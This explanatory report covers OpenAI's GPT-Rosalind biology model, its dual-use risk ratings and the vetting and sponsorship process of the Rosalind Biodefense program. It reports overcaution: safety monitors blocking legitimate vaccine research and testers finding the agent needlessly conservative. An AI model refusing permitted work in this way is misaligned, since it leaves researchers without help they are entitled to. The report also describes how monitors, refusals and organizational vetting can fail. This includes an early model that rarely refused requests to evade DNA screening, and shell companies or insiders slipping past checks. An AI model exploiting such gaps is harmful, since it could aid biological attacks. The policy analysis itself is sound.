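# Vetting and sponsored access in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program

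## GPT-Rosalind, dual-use biology and the Biodefense program

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI does not offer to the general public. The developers use it to build defenses against disease outbreaks and biological attacks, such as software that detects epidemics early or screens orders for custom-made DNA. OpenAI chooses the developers from applicants worldwide. It announced the program on 29 May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

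OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to answer advanced biology questions more freely than its general models do. To keep the model from people who might misuse it, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting the organizations that use it. Under this practice, which OpenAI calls trusted access, an organization must pass a review before it can use the riskier capability.

### What GPT-Rosalind does

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind model on 16 April 2026, followed by GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June and GPT-Rosalind-6 in October. It named the series after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA.

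OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents the model as a help in the early stages of research, when scientists have to piece together papers, databases and their own results. Researchers can ask it to gather and compare the published evidence on a question (literature synthesis), work out what a DNA sequence probably does, suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and analyze the resulting data. Axios's *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that OpenAI does not claim the model replaces expert judgment or real-world testing.

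GPT‑Rosalind can help a scientist carry out an analysis with several steps, each leaving a record that an expert can check, rather than just reply to typed questions as a chatbot does. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a scientist using the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study a liquid biopsy, a sample that carries fragments of a tumor's DNA. The model first turns the DNA records into an interactive notebook, which highlights KRAS G12C, a change in a single building block of a protein that drives many cancers. It then collects sourced findings on drugs that block the mutant protein and on how tumors become resistant to them. The scientist can inspect the altered spot on the protein and the pocket where a drug binds, and finishes with several options for follow-up work.

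Any Codex user can connect OpenAI's general models to the same add-ons, and through them to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. OpenAI made the restricted model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data. The gain in skill was fairly modest. On the company's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 63.2% against 55.8% on how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome. Outside biology, the two perform about equally well. They differ more in which questions they will answer.

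Sponsored developers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and receive the result. A developer's software sends a question to GPT-Rosalind and uses the answer, for example to draft a threat assessment of a suspicious DNA order. Sponsored developers use the API for free, according to OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Paying customers can also use it to build the model into their research applications and internal tools, but they too need OpenAI's approval, according to the company's product page, *Rosalind*. The API puts some distance between OpenAI and the person who reads the answer, because that person sees a product built by the developer.

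### Dual use

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Suppose a laboratory is growing a virus in living cells, but the virus fails to multiply, so someone describes the procedure to an AI model and asks what went wrong. A vaccine developer has good reason to ask, since many vaccines start from virus grown in quantity. A person trying to make a weapon could have the same problem and ask the same question. The model can't distinguish between them from the question alone, and a correct answer helps both equally.

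A model that sees only the text of a question can't tell whether a vaccine developer or a weapon maker is asking, so it risks either refusing legitimate research or helping someone make a weapon. Rewording the question doesn't solve this. OpenAI described the general problem in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The abilities that drive progress, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding experiments, could also help people with little expertise recreate known threats and help highly skilled people make weapons. Both groups would still need a laboratory and the right materials, which OpenAI considers a barrier, though not an absolute one.

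OpenAI's own tests show how closely the model's beneficial and dangerous capabilities are related. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes help with real laboratory protocols in its tests of the model's benefits, and troubleshooting failed protocols, including virology protocols, in its tests for dangerous capability. OpenAI describes the two groups of tests as related but distinct, which is fair, since the risk tests lean towards knowledge that a weapon maker would lack. But it would be hard to train a model to do well on the benefit tests and badly on the risk tests.

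An international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems, Axios reported. Such controls would limit what a model can learn. OpenAI instead gave GPT-Rosalind additional biological training and restricted which customers can use it. It considers whether each organization has a beneficial purpose, sound oversight and secure access.

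### The Preparedness Framework and system cards

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under a policy called the *Preparedness Framework*, and uses the ratings to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed a dozen people would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI says that its wider safety measures address many lesser harms too.

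Each field has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. A model reaches High capability in biology when it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the same person could manage with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At this level, OpenAI fears more frequent attacks of a familiar kind by terrorists and other non-state groups.

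A model has Critical capability in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new member of the class of agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats as most dangerous. It also qualifies if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the entire engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI says the result could be millions of deaths. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones.

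Before OpenAI releases a High model to outsiders, its security controls and protections against misuse must meet a standard set out in the policy. If a model reaches Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also consults outside experts, but they have no formal say.

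OpenAI now commonly rates its models High in biology. It first treated a model as High in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did so as a precaution. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives the same rating to all three models in a family meant for wide release. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is also rated High and below Critical, so its rating does not set it apart from models on general sale. In another field, cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*).

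These ratings appear in system cards, where OpenAI reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June 2026, five days after it announced Rosalind Biodefense, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* on 30 October. The cards are the closest thing to a public account of how OpenAI controls these models, but the company is writing about its own products and decides how much detail to give.

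### The two tracks of the May 2026 announcement

OpenAI made two offers on 29 May. In one, Rosalind Biodefense proper, it sponsors developers' access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build. It named areas it wanted to support, including epidemiological modeling, early detection, screening and non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures such as masks and cleaner indoor air that slow a disease without drugs. Universities, nonprofits, companies and government-affiliated teams can apply. OpenAI wants usable products and interventions from them, not only faster research.

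The other track opens the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners whose public-health or biodefense missions OpenAI has approved. They can use it for early-warning systems, diagnostics, outbreak response planning and developing medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that protect people against a biological threat. OpenAI promised sponsorship only to the developers. The first participants across both tracks included a group that screens DNA orders and a US national laboratory.

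OpenAI calls the thinking behind both tracks defensive acceleration. In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company argues that AI capabilities in biology will keep spreading regardless of what any one developer does, so trusted partners should build the strongest defenses before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. The plan also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so someone who thinks bioterrorism is unlikely could still see value in it. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on how soon attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. If they will have one soon, withholding GPT-Rosalind greatly hinders defenders and provides little protection. If they won't, each organization that OpenAI approves adds another way for the capability to leak.

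The trade journalist Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, interpreted OpenAI as setting its own terms for early government access to biological AI. Buntz noted that President Trump had, a little over a week earlier, postponed an executive order that would have created a government process to review the most powerful models before release. OpenAI told the press that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach, but no public authority set the terms of entry.

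### How much the vetting has to do

In its June system card, OpenAI names trusted access as the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model it trained "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries". OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it monitors use for signs of abuse. On its widely distributed flagship models, OpenAI runs automated monitors that can stop a potentially unsafe answer while the model is still generating it, but it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without them.

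A flagship model might refuse the earlier question about the failed virus culture, and if it began to answer, a monitor could still cut the answer off. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would probably answer, because the question is technical and not openly malicious, and no monitor would interrupt. If the person asking should not have had access, the mistake would have happened earlier, when OpenAI approved the organization or when the organization gave that person an account. OpenAI might notice afterwards and withdraw access, but the person would already have the answer.

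This arrangement is not necessarily bad. A review of customers draws on information that the text of a question lacks, such as who is asking, in what laboratory, and under whose supervision. When a vaccine developer and a weapon maker would phrase a question identically, reviewing the customer may well work better than judging the text. But OpenAI reviews organizations, while the questions come from individuals, day after day, and a respectable institute can employ someone with bad intentions. It is therefore unclear how much vetting must accomplish when a model refuses less, and whether anyone outside OpenAI can tell if it succeeds.

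Outsiders can test a model's refusals by sending it prompts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, examined OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, in versions with different safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, running without the automated filters around the model, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. To check OpenAI's review of customers, which can't be tested with prompts, an outsider would need to see both the applications OpenAI rejected and those it accepted, or apply under a false identity and see the result.

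## How OpenAI began vetting organizations, July 2025 to April 2026

In June 2025, ten months before it released GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI was planning to vet its biology customers. It expected its next models to reach High capability in biology, and it described two ways of offering them. The general public would get high-level answers on dual-use topics, without the detail a novice would need to do harm. Vetted institutions would get what OpenAI called "maximally helpful models", under rules it was still writing. OpenAI introduced the restrictions on the public first, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025.

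### ChatGPT agent's High rating

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI rated it High in biology as a precaution, the first time it had given a model that rating in this area. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models were already close to High, and that several seemingly minor improvements can together raise a model to that level.

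The tests suggested some new danger but were not conclusive. SecureBio gave the agent ten questions that required searching the scientific literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. OpenAI also invited seven experts to try a version that it had trained not to refuse. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and other researchers who already had laboratory experience. But it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and the experts expected that a beginner would also need practical skills and judgment.

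In another test, OpenAI quizzed people with no biology training on making anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. Those who used the agent averaged 50.5% on abrin, against 44.7% for those who used ordinary web searches, and did no better on anthrax. These results are less reassuring than they look, because OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect and ran it on the product with safeguards in place. The scores are therefore little evidence of what the underlying model could do.

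The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, approved of OpenAI acting before it had definitive evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* calls such precaution essential but leaves open whether OpenAI's framework can prevent misuse and still support beneficial work.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

OpenAI restricted a good deal of legitimate biology along with weapons work. It classed some requests, such as those for help evading DNA synthesis screening, as weaponization and trained the agent to refuse them all. It treated general scientific explanations as harmless. A middle category, which it called high-risk dual-use biology, covered any help that significantly advances the design, modification, growth or release of a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledged that this includes work on vaccines and drugs, but still trained the agent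 never to give detailed, practical help with anything in that category.

Two automated monitors supplemented the training. The first passed conversations about biology to the second, a reasoning model that checked whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI accepted that the monitors would sometimes block harmless work so that they would miss less dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the content it was meant to block, and about 35% of its flags were false alarms. Everyday use probably contains fewer borderline cases, so researchers may have had harmless work blocked less often than this test suggests.

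The false-alarm figure, however, leaves out many of the blocks that legitimate researchers would face. OpenAI counted a flag as correct whenever the content was high-risk dual-use biology, regardless of who was asking. If a vaccine developer asked why a virus would not grow and the monitor blocked the answer, OpenAI would count the block as correct. OpenAI had also asked 16 testers with biosafety-related doctorates to draw dangerous answers out of the agent, and they reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly conservative in a safe conversation.

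OpenAI soon extended the restrictions to its next flagship model, GPT-5, whose reasoning version it also treated as High in biology. When organizations use GPT-5 through the API, OpenAI sorts their requests by biological risk and warns any organization that repeatedly reaches the high-risk level. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to the model. A company that studies viruses could plausibly trigger this through its ordinary work.

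In 2026, some questions about biology still took longer to answer while an extra check ran, and the user might never see the answer, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. OpenAI says that a check does not by itself mean the user broke the rules.

### The Special Access Program

OpenAI acknowledges on a short help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Its remedy was to relax the safeguards for selected institutions. OpenAI calls its June 2025 biology post "recent" on the page, so it probably wrote most of the text that summer, although it updated the page around mid-June 2026.

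Only "select institutions" that already had a service agreement with OpenAI could join. They had to ask their account representative for an application, so a scientist with only a personal subscription could not join. OpenAI considered an institution's biosafety and security controls, other signs of good governance, and the institution's intended use of the models. It did not explain how it weighted these factors or how strong the controls had to be.

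An approved institution could get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. For instance, the model could help it find out why a virus culture had failed, while a member of the public would get only general advice. OpenAI continued to block answers associated with weaponization, apply its usage policies and monitor for abuse. In this respect the program was more cautious than the later release of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had no real-time blocking. If OpenAI had approved the wrong institution, that institution would have had access to sensitive dual-use help, but the monitors could still have stopped a request for help with a weapon.

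In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the program brought its own risk, because the product's overall safety would depend partly on how well the program worked, including the security of participating institutions. OpenAI considered this risk minimal because of the program's strict access conditions and vetting. But the program was still only a plan, so OpenAI was relying on the design of the process and had no record of how it performed.

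### The April 2026 launch and its three principles

With GPT-Rosalind, vetting became the ordinary way to get access to a model, whereas earlier it had exempted organizations from restrictions on a model. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to qualified US customers of Enterprise, its service for large businesses. According to Axios, Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, told reporters that the company limited access to get as much use from the model as possible while reducing the potential for misuse.

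The early customers included the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* also lists Novo Nordisk, Nvidia and the pharmacy school of the University of California, San Francisco. OpenAI had little need to confirm that these well-known organizations existed. Vetting became harder in June, when it extended access to eligible organizations worldwide, including some without an Enterprise account.

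OpenAI judges applicants on three principles, which cover the benefit of their research, how well they govern and oversee it, and how tightly they control who uses the model. In April it explained them in a single sentence. It gives concrete requirements in OpenAI's *Request access*, the GPT-Rosalind application form, as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- Beneficial use: the organization does legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedicine, improving public health or strengthening biodefense.
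- Governance and safety oversight: the organization has clear processes for reporting misconduct and complying with rules. It has controls to prevent misuse, including by insiders, and has made a particular person accountable for safety and oversight.
- Controlled access and security: only people with a defined, approved need can use the model, and each gets no more access than the work requires (least-privilege access). The organization withdraws access promptly and protects its systems against intruders and stolen accounts.

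In its April announcement, OpenAI already required misuse-prevention controls and a secure environment restricted to approved users. It did not mention an accountable person or a way to report misconduct, so the first customers may not have had to show either.

A hospital and a software company might understand "insider risk controls" quite differently. OpenAI was more specific in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a separate form for organizations that want to use its general models for biology. In the version of 27 June 2026, channels for reporting misconduct could include anonymous reporting or whistleblower protection. Baseline insider-risk controls could include regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a division of duties so that no one with special privileges acts alone. The organization also had to name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee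 use of the program. OpenAI may ask GPT-Rosalind applicants for something different, but these examples probably show what it has in mind.

### The review, step by step

In July 2026, an organization's application started with an online form. Its representative gave contact details and the organization's OpenAI account number, if it had one. By clicking "I certify", the representative declared that the information was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry. They then had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information.

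OpenAI also puts applicants outside government through what it calls business verification and compliance screening. In June, the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 described these checks as a supplement to OpenAI's broader review, which considers whether the applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance, and the ability to control access safely. A member of OpenAI's team reads the submission and follows up, and an approved organization must accept OpenAI's service terms. OpenAI does not describe the reviewers' training or the evidence that would satisfy them.

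The public record of these steps built up over several months:

| Part of the review | Earliest dated description |
|---|---|
| Qualification and safety review under the three principles | 16 April 2026, launch announcement (OpenAI) |
| Business verification and compliance screening, for applicants outside government | 3 June 2026, system card (OpenAI) |
| Certification, government ID check, basic business information and review by a team member | 27 July 2026, application form (OpenAI) |

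These dates don't show when OpenAI started each check. It had been verifying the identity of some API customers since April 2025, a year before GPT-Rosalind. Business Standard's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* reported that one person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days at the time. OpenAI could have used the same system for the first GPT-Rosalind customers, but the model's launch announcement mentions no ID or business check.

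OpenAI's general verification instructions give more detail on the ID and business checks, but they cover many products, so the process for GPT-Rosalind may differ. Under *API Organization Verification*, updated around October 2026, OpenAI accepts only an original, physical ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may ask for a selfie to compare with the ID photo. An organization gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its registered or operating address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may check these details against government registers and ask for proof that the person is authorized to act for the organization.

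OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a verification result, which makes it harder to talk an employee into approving a doubtful applicant. The company also does not give further details about individual decisions, so a genuine laboratory could struggle to learn why it failed, although OpenAI lets some applicants retry or appeal.

### What the checks can and cannot catch

The ID check should catch someone who applies under a false name, unless that person has a convincing forgery or an accomplice willing to show a real passport. But it can't establish that the organization knows about the application, since an employee could pass with genuine documents. OpenAI's June form for its general models requires the signer to confirm that they have authority to act for the organization. By November, OpenAI also required this authority for GPT-Rosalind, along with final approval from a verified owner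 or administrator, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

Checking a business register exposes a made-up company. It is less effective against a shell company, which exists legally but does little or no real business, because a shell company can have a valid registration number, an address and tax records. To catch one, OpenAI's reviewers would have to notice that it lacks a laboratory, scientists or a history of research. They would have a good chance if they looked closely, since a working research institute is much harder to fake than a registration.

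Compliance screening normally means comparing the names of a company and its owners with government lists of sanctioned people and organizations. OpenAI does not say which lists it uses, only that its checks help keep out fraudulent or unsuitable applicants and those it can't adequately trace. A sanctioned institute that applied in its own name would probably be rejected, but a partner that was on no list might well be approved even if it intended to pass the model's answers to that institute.

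If OpenAI discovers that an applicant's answer was false, the certification makes it hard for the applicant to claim that no one had asked for an accurate one. The certification alone can't reveal a false answer, because a dishonest applicant can click the button too.

None of this would reliably stop a real scientist who wants to do harm, because OpenAI's reviewers would have no reason to object. The scientist has a genuine passport and works for a well-known institute. Neither the scientist nor the institute is on a sanctions list, and the research project may be exactly what the institute approved. The scientist might also not decide to do harm until long after OpenAI had finished its review.

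OpenAI relies largely on the employer to manage this danger, through the insider-risk controls it requires. These controls could work, because a colleague with a safe way to report suspicions may notice something that no outside reviewer could. But OpenAI learns about the controls from the applicant, and neither the July form nor the June system card explains how it confirms that they exist in practice. An institute could truthfully certify that it has a misconduct hotline even if nobody uses it.

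This weakness matters because many of the people with approved access to GPT-Rosalind probably have laboratory experience. The seven specialists who tested ChatGPT agent thought that people with such experience stood to gain the most from the agent. A novice with no institution has little chance of getting GPT-Rosalind, but in planning for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also prepared for experts who might use a model to create or modify known threats.

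## How developers apply for sponsorship and are selected, from May 2026

OpenAI opened applications for sponsorship on 29 May 2026, the day it announced Rosalind Biodefense. Developers who want OpenAI to pay for their use of GPT-Rosalind fill in a different form from ordinary customers. The ordinary form mainly covers who the organization is and how it controls its staff. The sponsorship form also covers those controls, but most of it is about what the team wants to build, why AI would help and what good the project would do.

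### What OpenAI offers and who may apply

OpenAI gives sponsored developers free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised "launch support" but did not define it. This could mean engineering help, publicity or introductions to health agencies. Applicants have to give a rough budget and describe what they could accomplish with different levels of funding. This suggests OpenAI might pay for more than use of the model, but it doesn't promise anyone cash.

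A team can ask for help with existing software or with something it has yet to build. On the application page, OpenAI invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, small to midsized companies, and "other qualified research teams". The earlier announcement referred to "mission-driven companies" and set no limit on their size. A large drugmaker is therefore probably outside the intended group, although OpenAI could still accept one under the last category on the application page.

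OpenAI accepted sponsorship applications from any country from the first day, although GPT-Rosalind was still limited to US customers. OpenAI opened the model to organizations abroad on 3 June (Tech Times, *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update*, 2026). For the five days before that, developers outside the US could apply for sponsored access to a model they could not buy.

In October, OpenAI began using the phrase "sponsored access" for a second offer, the Rosalind Academic Plan. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the plan, which is for laboratories at US universities. The plan doesn't include the API, according to OpenAI's help page. A university team that wants to build GPT-Rosalind into defensive software would still need Biodefense sponsorship or ordinary API approval.

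### The application, with an invented example

Suppose a nonprofit in Ghana with twelve employees wants to detect outbreaks by testing sewage. Infected people shed viruses into wastewater, sometimes before any of them sees a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample at once, so a laboratory can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. The difficulty is that each sample contains many unfamiliar genetic fragments, nearly all harmless.

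The nonprofit's software would pick out the strangest fragments and send them to GPT-Rosalind. The model would draft a short note on what each fragment resembles, what researchers have published about similar viruses, and which laboratory test would confirm what it is. An epidemiologist would check the note before anyone alerted the health ministry. The idea suits the program well because OpenAI's June action plan lists metagenomic sequencing and sorting pathogen sequences by urgency among the early-warning work it wants to support.

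After contact details, the form has five parts with fourteen answer boxes in total. Each box allows up to 2,500 characters, so filling them all would take nearly 6,000 words. Six boxes cover the project itself, three the support requested, two responsible use and biosecurity, one security and access controls, and two the team's readiness.

**Project information.** OpenAI looks for proposals that are focused, technically credible and likely to have a real-world effect. A strong proposal explains the problem, why AI is "meaningfully useful" for it, what the team will build or study, and what success would look like. The nonprofit could propose to run its tool on two years of stored samples and compare the alerts with confirmed hospital cases, counting the days of warning and the false alarms. This test would also be "bounded enough to evaluate", a quality OpenAI favors in its action plan.

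In its guidance, OpenAI asks why the work needs AI, but not why it needs GPT-Rosalind in particular. The second question matters more for safety, because OpenAI's general models can already summarize papers and search biological databases. The nonprofit can answer it well, because whenever a new variant turned up in the sewage, the epidemiologist would need to ask which mutations make the virus behind COVID-19 spread more easily. Many chatbots refuse to discuss this, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, a repost of a TIME article of 24 April 2026.

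Under **Requested support**, the nonprofit would estimate how many samples it will process and how much model use each will require. Since OpenAI wants to see what different budgets would achieve, the nonprofit might describe a small version covering stored data from one city and a larger one monitoring eight treatment plants every week. Free API use would not pay for collecting samples, sequencing them or employing staff, so the nonprofit would do well to show that it has other funding for these.

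**Responsible use and biosecurity.** An explanation of why a mutation is alarming could also help someone choose a mutation to add to a virus. The nonprofit could reply that, through its software, it sends the model only sequences found in sewage and never asks how to change them. OpenAI prohibits the design, planning, optimization, conduct or troubleshooting of dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that makes a disease agent more harmful or more contagious) in a footnote to the action plan. It takes the definition from a US executive order and makes no exception for partners abroad. Interpreting a mutation that has already appeared in nature seems to be allowed. Predicting which mutations would help a virus spread next would be closer to the prohibited research, so if the nonprofit also wanted to do that, it would be wise to raise the issue before OpenAI did.

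**Security and access controls.** The nonprofit has about 400 words to explain who can use the model and how it keeps others out. It could state that three named analysts have access, that it removes an analyst's access on the day they leave, and that its software records every question. Health officials would receive finished reports and could not question GPT-Rosalind themselves. Even so, the tool might conflict with a rule OpenAI had published by November, which bars customer-facing products.

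**Team and organizational readiness.** To show that it can carry out its idea, the nonprofit could point to a bioinformatician who has analyzed sewage data before, an agreement with the water utility, and a health ministry official who has agreed to receive the alerts. The official's agreement may matter a lot, since OpenAI wants tools that people use in practice.

OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive, so the nonprofit has no deadline. OpenAI says it will contact applicants who qualify, but that it receives too many applications to give the rest detailed feedback. It doesn't state how long a decision takes. After two months without a reply, the nonprofit could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected its proposal or not yet read it.

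A team that refines its idea can submit the whole proposal again and mark it as a revision, but a rejected team has to guess what to revise. The nonprofit might spend weeks improving its plan to measure false alarms when the reviewers were concerned that three analysts shared one password.

### Judging the project and judging the team

OpenAI has to decide whether a project deserves support and whether it can safely give the team the model. It should turn down an applicant that fails on either count. The Ghanaian nonprofit, for example, might have an excellent project but poor control over its passwords, while a national laboratory with good security might propose something that an ordinary spreadsheet could do.

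The quality of a project is weak evidence about safety. The API accepts any question a developer's software sends, so an analyst at the nonprofit could ask GPT-Rosalind about something unrelated to sewage, and OpenAI's monitoring could catch this only afterwards. An appealing project may also make a reviewer less careful, since people tend to trust a team trying to stop epidemics. It would be safest to hold every team to a minimum standard of security, whatever the merits of its project. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does this or lets a strong project make up for weak controls.

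OpenAI also does not state on the sponsorship form that a chosen team must pass the review for ordinary customers, with its three principles and identity check. That requirement is a fairly safe inference from OpenAI's other documents. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI writes that the model is available only to approved customers and describes a review before any access is granted. On its product page, *GPT-Rosalind*, it states that use of the API is subject to "eligibility review and organizational approval". OpenAI mentions no exception for sponsored developers in either document. In the May announcement, it wrote of putting advanced capabilities in the hands of "vetted partners".

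In late November, OpenAI's help page explained how companies, universities and academic laboratories should apply for GPT-Rosalind but did not mention Biodefense sponsorship, so OpenAI may handle sponsored teams separately. The checks could also come before, after or alongside the project review. The order matters to applicants because a team that wins sponsorship and then fails an identity check has wasted a good deal of work.

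If the inference is right, the nonprofit could find the general review harder than writing the proposal. With twelve employees, it may be too small to divide duties as OpenAI suggests to applicants for its general models. Its location outside the United States could also make the review harder. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TIME in April that it is more difficult to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, according to Jaano Junction's repost, which raises a question of fairness to scientists in other countries. For example, an American reviewer may never have heard of a respected institute in Accra.

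The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has encountered the same difficulty with its own pandemic preparedness platform. It wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access to the data and tools they need. At a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, participants stressed that decisions about whom to trust must consider local context. A single checklist would be easier to apply evenly, but one designed for large American laboratories would exclude many careful teams elsewhere.

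### Sharing results and withholding dangerous ones

OpenAI asks applicants how they will make their results available, encourages them to share findings early, and gives priority to teams with a clear plan for doing so. It expects every project to aim for licensing or distribution "for maximal public benefit and sharing". The word "licensing" suggests that a company may charge for its product, as long as the product reaches the people who need it.

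This preference makes sense for most public-health software. If the nonprofit publishes its code, a health department in Peru can use it without writing its own, and other scientists can find its mistakes. But some defensive results are hazardous. The nonprofit might test its tool on computer-generated sequences that resemble altered viruses and find that certain alterations escape detection. A list of those alterations would help other defenders fix the same weakness, but it would also show an attacker how to avoid detection. The conflict is greater for a team that screens DNA orders, because a record of what its software misses is close to a set of instructions for getting past it.

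In the action plan, OpenAI commits to sharing its own high-level findings and methods where doing so does not create "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. The sharing instructions on the sponsorship form contain no such exception. An applicant could explain under responsible use that it would withhold some results, but it would not know whether this would help its application, and it might reasonably fear that a cautious plan would rank below a more open one.

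The nonprofit could resolve most of the conflict by sorting its results before publishing. It could release the code and overall accuracy figures to everyone, send the list of missed alterations only to health agencies and other vetted developers, and let someone outside the project decide the doubtful cases. More applicants would propose such plans if OpenAI told them it would not penalize them for withholding dangerous details.

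### OpenAI's case for sponsoring defenders

OpenAI gave its reasons briefly in the May announcement and at more length in the action plan it published on 4 June 2026. Its main argument is that defenders need a head start because AI's abilities in biology will spread anyway. The argument is stronger because defenses take a long time to build. A country that starts setting up a sewage-monitoring network only after an attack, for example, will be too late. OpenAI points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, factories, clinics and public trust, none of which a language model supplies.

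This reasoning supports early access but doesn't explain why OpenAI should pay for it. The reason to pay is that the people best placed to build a defense often can't charge for it. If the Ghanaian nonprofit prevents an epidemic, millions of people benefit without paying the nonprofit. Free use of the model removes one of such a team's costs, although it may be small compared with the cost of running a laboratory.

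The defenders' head start may be short. The TIME article that Jaano Junction reposted cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models have trailed the leading proprietary ones by three to seven months. If biology followed that pattern, a downloadable model as capable as the first GPT-Rosalind would have arrived between July and November 2026. A developer that OpenAI approved in June would have had at most about five months, which is very little time to build something and persuade a health agency to use it. However, the estimate covers AI in general, and a model with special biological training may take longer to match. OpenAI can also extend the lead by giving sponsored teams its later models, and it says in the action plan that it will.

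The premise that capabilities will spread regardless is also weaker than OpenAI makes it sound. Some developers of downloadable models have trained them partly on the output of leading proprietary systems, and the TIME article suggests that restricting access may slow this down. How quickly GPT-Rosalind's abilities spread would then depend partly on how many organizations OpenAI admits and how well they guard their accounts. This is a reason to choose sponsored developers carefully, and perhaps to choose few of them. Sponsorship can still be justified, because a few capable teams could produce tools that thousands of health workers use without access to the model.

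The action plan reaches well beyond sponsorship. OpenAI groups its intentions under five headings:

- giving defenders trusted access, with Rosalind Biodefense as an early route and a separate one for governments;
- speeding up medical countermeasures, in projects where experts can check what the model produces;
- building early-warning systems that strengthen existing surveillance bodies without displacing them;
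- improving diagnostics, preparedness and response, including better masks and cleaner indoor air;
- measuring both the risk that models add and the good that they do.

Much of the expensive work falls to others. OpenAI suggests that governments pay for testing facilities, strengthen manufacturing and help turn successful trials into lasting programs. In 2026, however, the US government was proposing to cut funding for parts of this work. Buntz reported that President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would take $356 million from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response and end its Hospital Preparedness Program, while sparing medical countermeasures and the national stockpile. Hospitals could then have nobody to act on warnings from a sponsored developer's system, even if the system is excellent.

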